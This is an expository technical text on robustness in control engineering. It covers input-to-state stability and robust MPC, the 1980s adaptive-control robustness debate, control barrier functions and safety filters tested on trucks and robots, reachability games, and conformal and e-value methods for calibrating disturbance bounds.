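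Some tasks require a discontinuous control law. A vehicle avoiding an obstacle must pass it on the left or the right, so its control law switches between the two at some line. If sensor noise makes the vehicle appear on alternating sides of that line, the controller can keep switching direction until the vehicle hits the obstacle. More frequent measurements make this worse because the vehicle has less time to move away from the line between decisions. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that the tolerable noise necessarily shrinks to zero as the interval between measurements does, and they propose two changes to standard MPC to make it more robust.

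### Input-to-state stability

So far "some robustness" has meant that small disturbances have small effects. *Input-to-state stability* (ISS) makes this exact. A loop x⁺ = f(x, w) has the property if, for every starting state, every bounded sequence of disturbances and every step k,

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the size of the largest disturbance so far.

The first term bounds the effect of the starting state. β increases with the initial distance and falls to zero as k grows. The second term bounds the lasting effect of the disturbances. γ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero, so this bound shrinks to zero as the disturbances do. Without disturbances, only the first term remains, and the inequality reduces to ordinary asymptotic stability. Rawlings notes that if the disturbances decay to zero, the state converges to the target.

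For the heated house with x⁺ = 0.5x + w, the inequality is

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2‖w‖.

For a steady disturbance of 0.1, the second term is 0.2, which is exactly the value at which the house settles. For the sluggish controller, with x⁺ = 0.9x + w, the factor is 10 instead of 2. The ISS bound therefore shows a difference between the two controllers that a nominal proof could not.

Teel's example does not have the property. With a sensor error of any size, the state can stay 1.41 from the origin forever, so γ would have to be at least 1.41 for every positive error and zero when there is no error, which is impossible for a continuous function.

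To prove ISS, engineers use a weaker version of Lyapunov's second condition:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ V(x) − α₃(|x|) + σ(‖w‖),

where σ is a function of the same kind as γ. V may now rise near the target, but it must fall wherever α₃(|x|) exceeds σ(‖w‖).

*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) uses this condition to show that many predictive controllers are robust even though their designers ignored disturbances. The paper assumes a continuous model, continuous costs, limited inputs and a terminal region of a suitable shape. It replaces hard limits on the state with penalties, because a disturbance can make a hard limit impossible to satisfy. Under these assumptions, for any bounded range of starting conditions, there is some δ > 0 such that the loop satisfies the ISS inequality for all disturbances up to δ.

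Their proof compares the cost of one fixed plan from two nearby states. This cost is always continuous, so the optimal cost does not have to be. The simple controller also moves every state on the edge of the terminal region strictly inside it, so after a small disturbance the old plan with one added input still ends in the region. In Teel's example the terminal region was a single point, which left no margin for a disturbance.

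The theorem guarantees that δ is positive but does not give its value, and in a given design it could be far smaller than the disturbances the plant will meet. Rawlings (2025) remarks that every control system fails under large enough disturbances, and gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. Designers who need protection against disturbances up to a definite size usually include the set of those disturbances in the optimisation. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) does this for nonlinear plants. Its controller plans both its inputs for the undisturbed case and its reactions to future disturbances, and it requires the state and input limits to hold for every disturbance in the set.

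Input-to-state stability bounds the state's distance from a target, so it does not by itself keep the state within a given safe set. A related property, input-to-state safety, bounds how far the state can go outside that set.

### Convergence despite disturbance

An ISS loop may never reach its target while disturbances continue. For some disturbances engineers can prove more. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, point out that the literature has used "robust asymptotic stability" for two different properties. They keep this name for ISS and use *strong* asymptotic stability for convergence to the target despite the disturbance. The inequality for strong stability has no second term:

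|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) for every sequence of disturbances in the set.

Both are robust guarantees, but they promise different things.

Strong stability is possible only if the target remains an equilibrium under every disturbance in the set. Wind rules out strong stability because it cools a house even when the house is at its target temperature. A heater with the wrong strength does not rule it out, because the controller in the simple house model sets the heat to zero at the target, so the error has no effect there.

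Kuntz and Rawlings illustrate this with

x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u,

which could describe a storage tank or a vehicle on a track. The parameter θ is the error in the strength of the input, and the controller's model assumes θ = 0. The controller plans two steps ahead with inputs between −1 and 1, and penalises the squares of the state and the input equally. Its control law turns out to be u = −0.6x, cut off at −1 and 1. The cutoff takes effect when |x| exceeds 5/3.

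Closer to the target than that, the closed loop is

x⁺ = (1 − 0.6(1 + θ))x.

Near the target, the state shrinks if the factor in front of x lies strictly between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < 0.6(1 + θ) < 2, or −1 < θ < 7/3. Further away, the input moves the state towards the target by 1 + θ, which is less than 10/3 for θ in the same range. The point equally far on the other side of the target is more than 10/3 away, so the state cannot overshoot to a greater distance than it started from. The nominal controller therefore reaches the target even if the input has almost no effect or is more than three times as strong as modelled.

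At θ = −1 the input has no effect and the state stays where it is. Below −1 the input pushes the state away from the target, and the state grows without limit. At θ = 7/3 a state near the target jumps back and forth between x and −x. Above 7/3 it moves away from the target, but the limit on the input stops the growth. With θ = 3, a state that starts at x = 3 moves to −1, 1.4, −1.96 and 2.04, then alternates between the last two values forever. Kuntz and Rawlings class this behaviour as robust but not strong stability.

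If θ = 0 and an outside disturbance adds 0.1 to the state at every step, the state settles at about 0.17, the solution of x = 0.4x + 0.1. If the disturbance adds 1.1 instead, the largest permitted input cannot offset it, and the state grows by at least 0.1 per step.

Earlier theory of inherent robustness was not enough to predict convergence in this example. Kuntz and Rawlings prove convergence for a broad class of controllers with quadratic costs if the target stays an equilibrium, the model is smooth enough and the mismatch is small enough. Convergence can fail with other costs, and they construct a continuous plant whose predictive controller is robustly but not strongly stable. They also apply their results to an upright pendulum whose model has wrong parameters and omits some dynamics.

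### The adaptive controllers of the 1970s

Omitted dynamics had already caused a dispute in *adaptive control*, where the controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so the designer does not need to know the plant's parameters in advance. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive schemes were globally stable, meaning that the plant's output would converge to the desired output from any starting point.

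Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that these proofs did not apply to real plants. The proofs all allowed the plant's parameters to be unknown, but they assumed that the designer knew its *relative degree*, roughly the number of stages of integration between the command and the output. Every physical plant has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, and these usually make its relative degree higher than the model's.

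Their example was a plant with the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer knows only the first factor, a simple lag that takes about one second to respond. The second factor represents omitted dynamics that die out about fifteen times faster and hardly affect slow signals. The command is u = kᵣr + kᵧy, where r is the desired output and y is the measured output. The adaptation changes each of the parameters kᵣ and kᵧ at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error and the signal that parameter multiplies.

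If the model were exact, the loop would be stable for any negative kᵧ. With the second factor included, a standard stability test shows that the loop becomes unstable when kᵧ falls below about −17, and at that limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The simulations started from kᵧ = −0.65, well inside the stable range.

| Desired output r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
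| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 80 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within about 10 minutes |
| 0 | constant 3 | unstable within about 20 minutes |

The two slowest failures were the most troubling because the output seemed to settle, with a small remaining error, while kᵧ drifted steadily towards the unstable range. In the fourth simulation, the disturbance adds the same sine wave to both the tracking error and the measured output. The product of two such waves generally has a nonzero average, which the adaptation keeps adding to kᵧ. A smaller disturbance only slows the drift. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability.

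Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to parts of the adaptation mechanism with infinite gain, meaning that the size of the output can exceed any fixed multiple of the size of the input. The small gain theorem requires the gains around a loop to multiply to less than 1, so it cannot be used to prove that a loop with such a component is stable. They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms "with confidence in practical designs".

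Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, gave another explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant desired output contains enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In this example, any pair with kᵣ + kᵧ = 0.5 makes the output match a constant r, so the parameters can settle anywhere on a line, and nothing stops a disturbance from pushing them along it. A sine wave of suitable frequency and size determines both parameters and removes the drift. If the designer cannot choose the desired output, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting when the data are uninformative.

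Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such test signals can help but warned that they don't fully solve the problem. A test signal must be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and even then the system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. Filtering the measurements did not solve the problem either.

Early versions of the paper had circulated at conferences since 1980, and Åström credited them with inspiring much of the research on robust adaptation. He thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" as a young PhD. In the following years researchers modified the adaptation laws to stop the drift. One common modification, called projection, keeps the parameters within limits that the designer sets beforehand.

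General proofs took much longer. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still described robustness to omitted dynamics as a long-standing problem, and used projection to solve it for linear plants in which sensors measure every state. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), later gave conditions under which all signals stay bounded from any starting point. It also found that adaptation improves on a fixed controller when the omitted dynamics have only a small effect.

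## Staying inside a safe set, with and without disturbance

The adaptive controllers failed because nothing pushed a drifting parameter back before it reached the unstable range. A safety guarantee can have the same weakness. Suppose a system must keep x at or below 1, and its model is dx/dt = 0. In the model, a state at 0.9 stays there forever, so the system is safe. But if the real x drifts upwards at any constant rate, however slow, it eventually reaches the limit. At 0.001 per second, this takes 100 seconds.

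The fragility in Teel's example came from a discontinuity, but this model has no margin even though it is linear and smooth. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022) write in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* that safety is "not robust in nature".

### The barrier condition

To prove that a safe set is forward invariant without calculating trajectories, engineers describe the set with a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the limit x ≤ 1, they can use h = 1 − x, the distance left before the limit. This h is a *barrier function* if it satisfies

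dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. The condition lets the state approach the boundary, but ever more slowly, as a careful driver approaches a stop line. With α(h) = 2h, h never falls below h(0)e^(−2t), which is always positive.

Earlier versions of the condition required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the state could never move closer to the boundary. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) prove that the weaker condition is enough. On the boundary α(h) is zero, so h cannot decrease there, and by Nagumo's theorem the state cannot leave the set. This requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the boundary. The function (1 − x)³ describes the same set as 1 − x, but its slope at x = 1 is zero, so its rate of change there is zero however fast x is crossing the limit.

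The system dx/dt = 0 satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set, since 0 ≥ −α(h) whenever h ≥ 0. Just outside the set, −α(h) is positive, so the condition would require the state to move back toward the set, but the state does not move. Xu and colleagues therefore consider systems that also satisfy the condition in a region around the safe set. They show that if the safe set is bounded, the state stays within a slightly larger set under a small, persistent disturbance, and that this larger set grows with the disturbance.

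### Three guarantees for one system

Consider a trolley that must stay behind a line at x = 1. A controller commands its speed u, and an unknown error d adds to it:

dx/dt = u + d.

With h = 1 − x, this gives dh/dt = −u − d.

A simple rule is u = 2(1 − x), which slows the trolley in proportion to the distance left. If d = 0, then dh/dt = −2h, so the barrier condition holds with α(h) = 2h and the trolley never crosses the line. This guarantee is nominal because it assumes d = 0. If d = 0.2, the trolley moves toward x = 1.1, where 2(1 − x) + 0.2 = 0. Starting from x = 0, it crosses the line after 1.2 seconds.

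Even so, the rule limits how far the trolley can go. Since dh/dt = −2h − d, h increases whenever it is below −|d|/2, so a trolley that starts behind the line never passes 1 + |d|/2. This property is called *input-to-state safety*. The loop keeps the state inside a set that contains the safe set and grows with the disturbance. It is the counterpart of input-to-state stability, with the safe set in place of a target. The engineer does not need to know the size of the disturbance in advance, but the original limit is guaranteed only if there is no disturbance.

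To keep the limit itself, the rule has to allow for the disturbance beforehand. With u = 2(1 − x) − 0.2, the rate of change is

dh/dt = −2h + (0.2 − d),

which is at least −2h for every d up to 0.2. This is a robust guarantee for the disturbance set |d| ≤ 0.2. Its cost is that the trolley stops short of the line, at 0.9, when there is no disturbance. If d is really 0.3, outside the set, the trolley settles at 1.05.

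| Constant disturbance d | Nominal rule settles at | Robust rule settles at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

The robust rule is equivalent to the nominal rule for a line at 0.9, u = 2(0.9 − x). Engineers had long left such buffers, but Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, remark that the literature offered no way to estimate how large a buffer should be. For the trolley, the buffer should be the largest disturbance divided by 2.

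A higher gain would shrink the buffer. Under u = 20(1 − x), a disturbance of 0.2 carries the trolley only to 1.01. But this rule overshoots the line if its measurements are more than about 0.018 seconds late, while the original rule overshoots only if they are more than about 0.18 seconds late.

### Conditions for general systems

Designers usually want a controller to do more than avoid a limit. A *safety filter* sits between an ordinary controller and the plant. It passes on the controller's command if the command satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise changes it just enough to satisfy the condition. This works only if h is a *control barrier function*, meaning that every state in the safe set has at least one available input that satisfies the condition. For example, a vehicle whose brakes are too weak may have no such input in some states.

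For a nominal guarantee, the input only has to satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h) when d = 0. For a robust guarantee, a single input must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every d in the disturbance set,

because the controller does not know d when it acts. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, show that many published robust barrier functions are special cases of this condition. For input-to-state safety, Kolathaya and Ames use

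dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − ι(|d|) for every d up to some size,

where ι is another increasing function that starts at zero. If α(h) = ah for some constant a, the loop keeps the set where h ≥ −ι(δ)/a, with δ the size of the largest disturbance. For the trolley's nominal rule, ι(|d|) = |d| and a = 2, which gives the bound of 1.1 for a disturbance of 0.2.

A nominally safe controller may not have this property for disturbances of every size. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

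dx/dt = −x + x²(u + d)

with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0 and no disturbance, x moves towards zero, so doing nothing is safe. But the effect of d grows with the square of x. If x starts at 2 and d = 1, the model's state goes to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The controller u = −x² removes the problem. It is strongest where the disturbance has the most effect, and it keeps x below 2 + δ²/4.

This controller is an instance of a general method, in which the designer adds a term to the input that pushes h upwards. The term is proportional to how strongly the input affects h, divided by a constant ε. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, show that with α(h) = ah, a system that starts in the set where h ≥ −εδ²/(4a) stays there. A smaller ε gives a tighter bound but pushes the system further from the boundary,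 which often reduces performance. They therefore let ε grow with h, so that the extra push is strong near the boundary and weak well inside the safe set.

Applying the method to the trolley's nominal rule with ε = 5 subtracts 0.2 from the command, which gives the robust rule above. The bound is then x ≤ 1 + 0.625δ². For δ = 0.4 this is 1.1, which is exactly where the trolley settles. For δ = 0.2 it is 1.025, although the robust proof shows that the trolley never passes 1. The strength of a controller's guarantee can therefore depend on which condition the engineer checks.

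A safety filter can also undermine other guarantees, because while it is changing commands, the plant is no longer under the controller whose gain and phase margins the designer calculated. In the flight-control simulations in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a filter kept the aircraft's pitch rate within its limits but substantially altered the loop's dynamics whenever it was active. The paper concludes that the filter does not generally preserve the original controller's robustness.

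### When a barrier function must exist

If a designer cannot find a barrier function, the system may be unsafe, or the search may have missed a function that exists. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, recall that if some sufficiently regular controller keeps the state in a bounded safe set, any smooth h that describes the set satisfies the nominal barrier condition for some α, provided the slope of h does not vanish on the boundary. This includes systems with no margin, such as dx/dt = 0 with the safe set |x| ≤ 1.

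A *strict* barrier function satisfies dh/dt > 0 everywhere on the boundary, so the undisturbed state moves inwards there. The system dx/dt = 0 cannot have one, because its state never moves and so dh/dt = 0 for every function h. At the line, the trolley's nominal rule gives dh/dt = 0 and the robust rule gives 0.2.

Ratschan (2017) proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that robustly safe systems have strict barrier functions. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches a given set of unsafe states, even when its velocity differs from the model's by up to ε at every moment. The theorem assumes a smooth model, a bounded set of safe states, and a gap between the starting states and the unsafe ones.

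The proof constructs the function from K, the set of all states that the system can reach from the starting states under disturbances up to ε. An undisturbed trajectory cannot leave K or run along its boundary, because a small disturbance could then push it to a state outside K, and K contains every state reachable under such disturbances. Every such trajectory that meets the boundary therefore crosses it once, inwards. Near the boundary, let h be the time since the crossing, negative before it, so that dh/dt = 1. Ratschan shows that h is continuous near the boundary and then smooths it.

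The trolley's robust rule gives a simple case. Suppose the trolley starts at or below 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Disturbances of that size can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.95, so this is the boundary of K. An undisturbed trolley at 0.95 moves back towards 0.9, and for x above 0.9 the time since the crossing is

h = ½ ln(0.05/(x − 0.9)).

At x = 0.925, for example, h is about 0.35 seconds.

Maghenem and Ghanbarpour removed the requirement that the set of safe states be bounded and allowed models in which several trajectories can start from the same state. Their definition lets the tolerable disturbance vary from state to state and shrink towards zero far away. A strict barrier function proves robust safety, and every robustly safe continuous model with a gap between its starting and unsafe states has such a function.

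The theorem does not give the size of ε, but a strict barrier function gives a margin for the set it describes. This margin is the lowest inward speed on the boundary, which is 0.2 for the robust rule and the line at x = 1.

These definitions cover errors in the velocity, but a system that tolerates such errors may not tolerate any error in its sensors. *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Karaki, 2022) gives an example with a safe range from −2 to 0. The state moves right at speed 2 when it is below zero and left at speed 1 when it is above. A velocity error of up to 1 cannot carry it past zero. But if the sensor reads even slightly too low, the controller keeps driving the state to the right even past zero. The example depends on the sudden switch at zero. Maghenem and Karaki prove that if the closed loop is continuous, robust safety implies some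 tolerance of sensor errors.

### Reachability as a game

A barrier function designed by hand may protect a much smaller set than the plant allows. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest set that any controller can protect against a given disturbance set. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and an opponent chooses disturbances to cause it. A controller that avoids failure whatever the opponent chooses is also safe against real wind or friction, as long as these stay within the disturbance set.

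Let g(x) measure how far the state is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The *value* V(x) is the smallest g that will ever occur if the game starts at x and both sides play as well as possible. For a system that moves in steps, x⁺ = f(x, u, d), it satisfies the *Isaacs equation*:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The smallest value of g along a trajectory is either its present value or its smallest future value. The opponent chooses d after seeing u, which makes the analysis more conservative. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robust safe set. From any other state, the opponent can make any controller fail.

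Braking for an obstacle is a game that is easy to solve. Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², but the road and the brakes can change this by up to 2 m/s² either way. The controller's best choice is to brake fully, and the worst disturbance reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s². At distance p from the obstacle and speed v, the car needs v²/8 metres to stop, so V = p − v²/8. At 20 m/s it needs 50 metres. If the brakes always worked as modelled, it would need about 33 metres, so a car 40 metres from the obstacle is nominally safe but not robustly safe. A car exactly 50 metres away has no margin, and it hits the obstacle if the disturbance reduces its deceleration by 2.1 m/s² instead of 2.

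Oh and colleagues prove that V is itself a robust barrier function for discrete-time systems, so a filter based on V protects the entire largest set. But V is hard to calculate because the standard method uses a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and 36 variables need 10⁷².

Their four-legged robot has 36 variables. They trained neural networks to approximate both V and the worst disturbance, and tested the resulting filter in simulation against an adversary that could apply up to 50 newtons anywhere on the robot's torso. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the filter and in 16% of trials without it. A filter that intervened only at the last moment, by switching to a backup controller, kept it safe in 38%. These results are empirical, because the theorem applies only to the exact V. On a pendulum with two variables, where they could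 also solve the game on a grid, the learned safe set nearly matched the largest one.

### Nominal and robust filters on a truck

Both filters on the simulated robot were designed for disturbances. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) compared a nominal filter with an input-to-state safe one on a full-size truck.

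The truck, a heavy tractor without a trailer, followed another vehicle that braked hard. Its barrier function h was the distance to that vehicle minus a minimum safe distance, which depended on both speeds and was about 21.5 metres when both drove at 16 m/s. The model assumed that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded. To make the runs comparable, the researchers sent the truck the same recording of a braking manoeuvre each time, as if it came from the vehicle ahead, and calculated h from the recording.

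In simulation, the ordinary cruise controller followed too closely, and the nominal filter prevented this. On the real truck, the filter consistently failed to prevent it. The engine and brakes responded late, and the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers added the recorded difference to the simulation, the filter failed there too.

They then designed the input-to-state safe filter for differences of up to 4.5 m/s². It adds braking in proportion to 1/ε(h), where ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh). A smaller ε₀ means more braking, and a larger λ concentrates the added braking near the limit. They tried nine settings, running each three times, and five of the settings kept h above zero. The table gives six of the nine. The last column is the increase in the truck's following distance before the braking, when the intended distance was 25 metres.

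| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h (m) | Observed minimum of h (m) | Extra following distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 | 22.09 | 25.43 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 | 1.02 | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 | 0.78 | 4.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 | 0.35 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 | −0.45 | 3.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 | −1.27 | 2.22 |

The second and third settings behaved almost identically on the road, but their guarantees are very different. A guarantee that the truck will come no more than 202.5 metres too close is worthless at a following distance of 30 metres. A guarantee of no more than 7.01 metres still leaves about 14.5 metres between the vehicles when both drive at 16 m/s. The guarantees also do not predict which settings will stay within the original limit. The last setting has the strongest guarantee in the table but broke the limit by 1.27 metres.

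The researchers did not prove for any setting that h stays above zero. With ε₀ = 0.5, the extra braking at the limit is about 3.2 m/s² when both vehicles drive at 16 m/s, which is less than the 4.5 m/s² in the design. The truck kept its distance with some settings, but this was observed in one braking manoeuvre. The 4.5 m/s² figure is also empirical, based on runs with the nominal filter. The error that a slow brake causes depends on the command, and the new filter issues different commands, so the figure may not apply to it.

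Experiments on other robots have given similar results. In *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, Kim and Sloth (2025) had a robot arm polish an aluminium plate while trying to keep its contact force within bounds. The force went out of bounds with a filter that ignored errors in the model, but not with one that allowed for them.

A filter can also estimate the disturbance as it runs and compensate for it, instead of always assuming the worst case. But the estimate has errors. In *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025), two filters of this kind let a robot exceed its limit by 0.6 and 0.4 millimetres. Both kept the robot within its limit once they included a bound on the estimation error.

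If the disturbances are random, a designer can instead limit the probability of leaving the safe set. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a test in which a four-legged robot crossed a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the safe set. The probabilistic filter, based on data from 5,000 earlier steps on the same course, kept it inside in four runs out of five.

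## Choosing the set of disturbances a guarantee covers

The researchers who tested safety filters on a truck designed one filter for acceleration errors of up to 4.5 m/s², because the errors in earlier runs had reached about 4 m/s². If the errors had reached 6 m/s² on another road, the calculations would still have been correct but would no longer have applied to the truck. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes robust control as design for a true system that lies in a "ball" around a known model, with reliable bounds on the model's error. The theory mostly assumes these bounds are given, so the designer has to find them.

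### Four descriptions of a disturbance set

The simplest way to describe the set is to bound the size of the disturbance, such as |w| ≤ 0.1 for the heated house. The bound can come from a specification, such as the strongest wind the heating must cope with, or from a calculation. For example, the controller in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* uses a linear approximation of a nonlinear plant. The greatest curvature of the plant's equations gives a bound on the approximation error, and this bound grows with the square of the distance from the planned path.

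Designers can also base the bound on measurements, but a later disturbance may exceed the largest one recorded. If an engineer has recorded 99 disturbances, and the next is as likely as any of them to be the largest of the hundred, it has a 1% chance of exceeding them all. In a linear loop, the largest deviation a disturbance can cause is proportional to the disturbance's size, so if the largest disturbance is 50% bigger than the designer assumed, the heated house can stray 50% further from its target.

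A range of parameters suits a plant whose equations are known but whose constants are not, which Caltech's *Robust Performance* calls parametric uncertainty. The range might come from a manufacturer's tolerances or from experiments on the plant, and it can be too narrow. It can also be wrong because the parameter changes during operation, since a loop with several states can be stable for every fixed value yet unstable when the value keeps changing. Finally, the plant may behave in a way that no parameter value describes, as happened with the adaptive controllers of the 1970s.

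For missing dynamics, engineers usually let the bound depend on frequency, because models tend to describe slow behaviour well and fast behaviour badly. This bound is the weight W in the test for robust stability. Engineers can measure the plant's response to sine waves several times and choose W large enough to cover the spread at each frequency. They can also calculate W for a known type of error. For example, an unmodelled delay of up to 0.1 seconds changes the response by at most 10% at 1 radian per second, but by up to 96% at 10 and 200% at 31. If the measurements stop at 10 radians per second, the values of W at higher frequencies are guesses, and if they are too low, a control loop can pass the test and still be unstable.

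A probability distribution describes how often disturbances of each size occur. Engineers usually fit it to data, which contain few of the rare, large disturbances that matter most for safety. Suppose that the hourly values of w in the heated house are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The house is then outside the band |x| ≤ 0.25 for about one hour in 67,000. If the standard deviation is really 0.075, which is 50% larger, the house is outside the band for about one hour in 260, or about 260 times as often.

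### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The robust guarantees so far are *worst-case* guarantees, which hold for every disturbance in the set, however unlikely, so the engineer does not need to know how often each one occurs. A *probabilistic* guarantee allows some failures, so the controller does not have to handle the rarest disturbances. But it depends on an assumption about how often disturbances occur, and the frequencies of past weather do not apply to disturbances caused by someone tampering with a thermostat.

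A probabilistic guarantee also needs a stated time period. If a house has an independent 1% chance of leaving its band each hour, it has a 63% chance of leaving at least once in 100 hours. With normally distributed disturbances, no controller can keep the house in a fixed band forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs.

Engineers often combine the two kinds of guarantee. The engineer with 99 recordings can prove that the house stays in its band for every disturbance up to the largest one recorded. The proof covers the worst case within that set, but the next disturbance still has a 1% chance of falling outside it.

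### Bounds calibrated on past errors

*Conformal prediction* generalizes this reasoning about recorded disturbances. Given 99 past errors, it sorts them by size and uses the 90th smallest as the bound. If all orderings of these errors and the next one are equally likely, the next error has at least a 90% chance of staying within the bound, whatever the distribution of errors. In general, with n past errors and a permitted failure probability α (no longer the function in the barrier condition), the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list.

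The assumption about orderings is called *exchangeability*. Drift breaks it, because if errors are growing, the next one is more likely than the others to be the largest. Feedback can break it too, because a controller with a smaller bound takes the plant closer to its limits, where the errors may differ from those in the calibration data. The truck's figure of 4.5 m/s² has the same weakness.

In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) give a deterministic and a probabilistic version of a safety theorem for a controller that moves a seven-joint robot arm. The controller estimates the disturbance from measured positions. This estimate lags behind the true disturbance, so its error depends on how fast the disturbance changes. If the designer knows a bound on this rate, the arm is guaranteed to stay in its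 safe set. In the probabilistic version, the controller estimates the bound by conformal prediction from a sliding window of recent data. They state that the arm then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α, assuming the data within the window are exchangeable.

The calculation behind the probabilistic version does not fully support it. The conformal bound covers the rate of change at a single step with probability 1 − α, whereas staying in the safe set depends on every step. The controller runs 1,000 times a second, so with α = 0.1 the rate could exceed its bound at an average of 100 steps per second without contradicting the calculation. Many of these excesses would be harmless, but a probability for a whole run needs a further argument. The bound also assumes exchangeability, which is doubtful because in one experiment the disturbance began to vary much more after the researchers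 attached a partly filled water bottle to the moving arm.

The method did work in their safety test, in which the arm had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. The arm crossed the wall when the filter ignored disturbances, and also when the filter compensated for the estimated disturbance but did not allow for errors in the estimate. The arm stayed on the safe side when the filter used the conformal bound, and this filter was less conservative than filters with fixed bounds.

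*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a version of conformal prediction that does not need exchangeability. The method raises a threshold whenever an error exceeds it and otherwise lowers it slightly. With α = 0.1, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the two balance when one error in ten exceeds the threshold. This long-run average holds for any bounded sequence of errors, even one that an opponent chooses. But it does not limit when the failures occur, so it does not protect a quadcopter that crashes at the first failure.

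The designer must still supply a limit L on how fast the disturbance changes. Cherenson and Panagou assume this limit is known. They need it to bound the strongest disturbance because their method measures the error that accumulates over a short period, and a brief, strong gust adds little to that error. Over a long enough period, a disturbance that peaks at D adds at least D²/(2L) to the accumulated error q, so D is at most √(2Lq). If the true L is four times the assumed one, the peak can be twice the calculated bound.

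In their simulation, a quadcopter had to fly through a narrow gap in changing wind. The bound covered the disturbance 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter got through. The quadcopter hit an obstacle when the controller used a bound from a different method, which covered the disturbance only half the time. The researchers then stopped the controller's neural network from adapting to the wind. The model's errors grew, the bound grew with them, and the controller could no longer find a safe path through the gap.

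### Certifying a margin while disturbances shift

Another method, from *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026), tests possible margins while the controller runs. At each step, it measures how far the barrier function falls below its predicted value. A margin is large enough for that step if it covers the shortfall. The controller starts with a large margin that the designer knows to be safe, then looks for smaller margins that the shortfall exceeds with probability below a limit α.

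For each candidate margin, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is at least α at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. With α = 0.1, one possible rule multiplies the evidence by 1.05 when the margin covers the shortfall and by 0.55 when it does not. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

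The controller can therefore check the evidence after every step and certify the margin once the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. Statisticians call such measures of evidence *e-values*. The test remains valid under feedback and drift because it doesn't require the steps to be independent or the distribution to stay the same.

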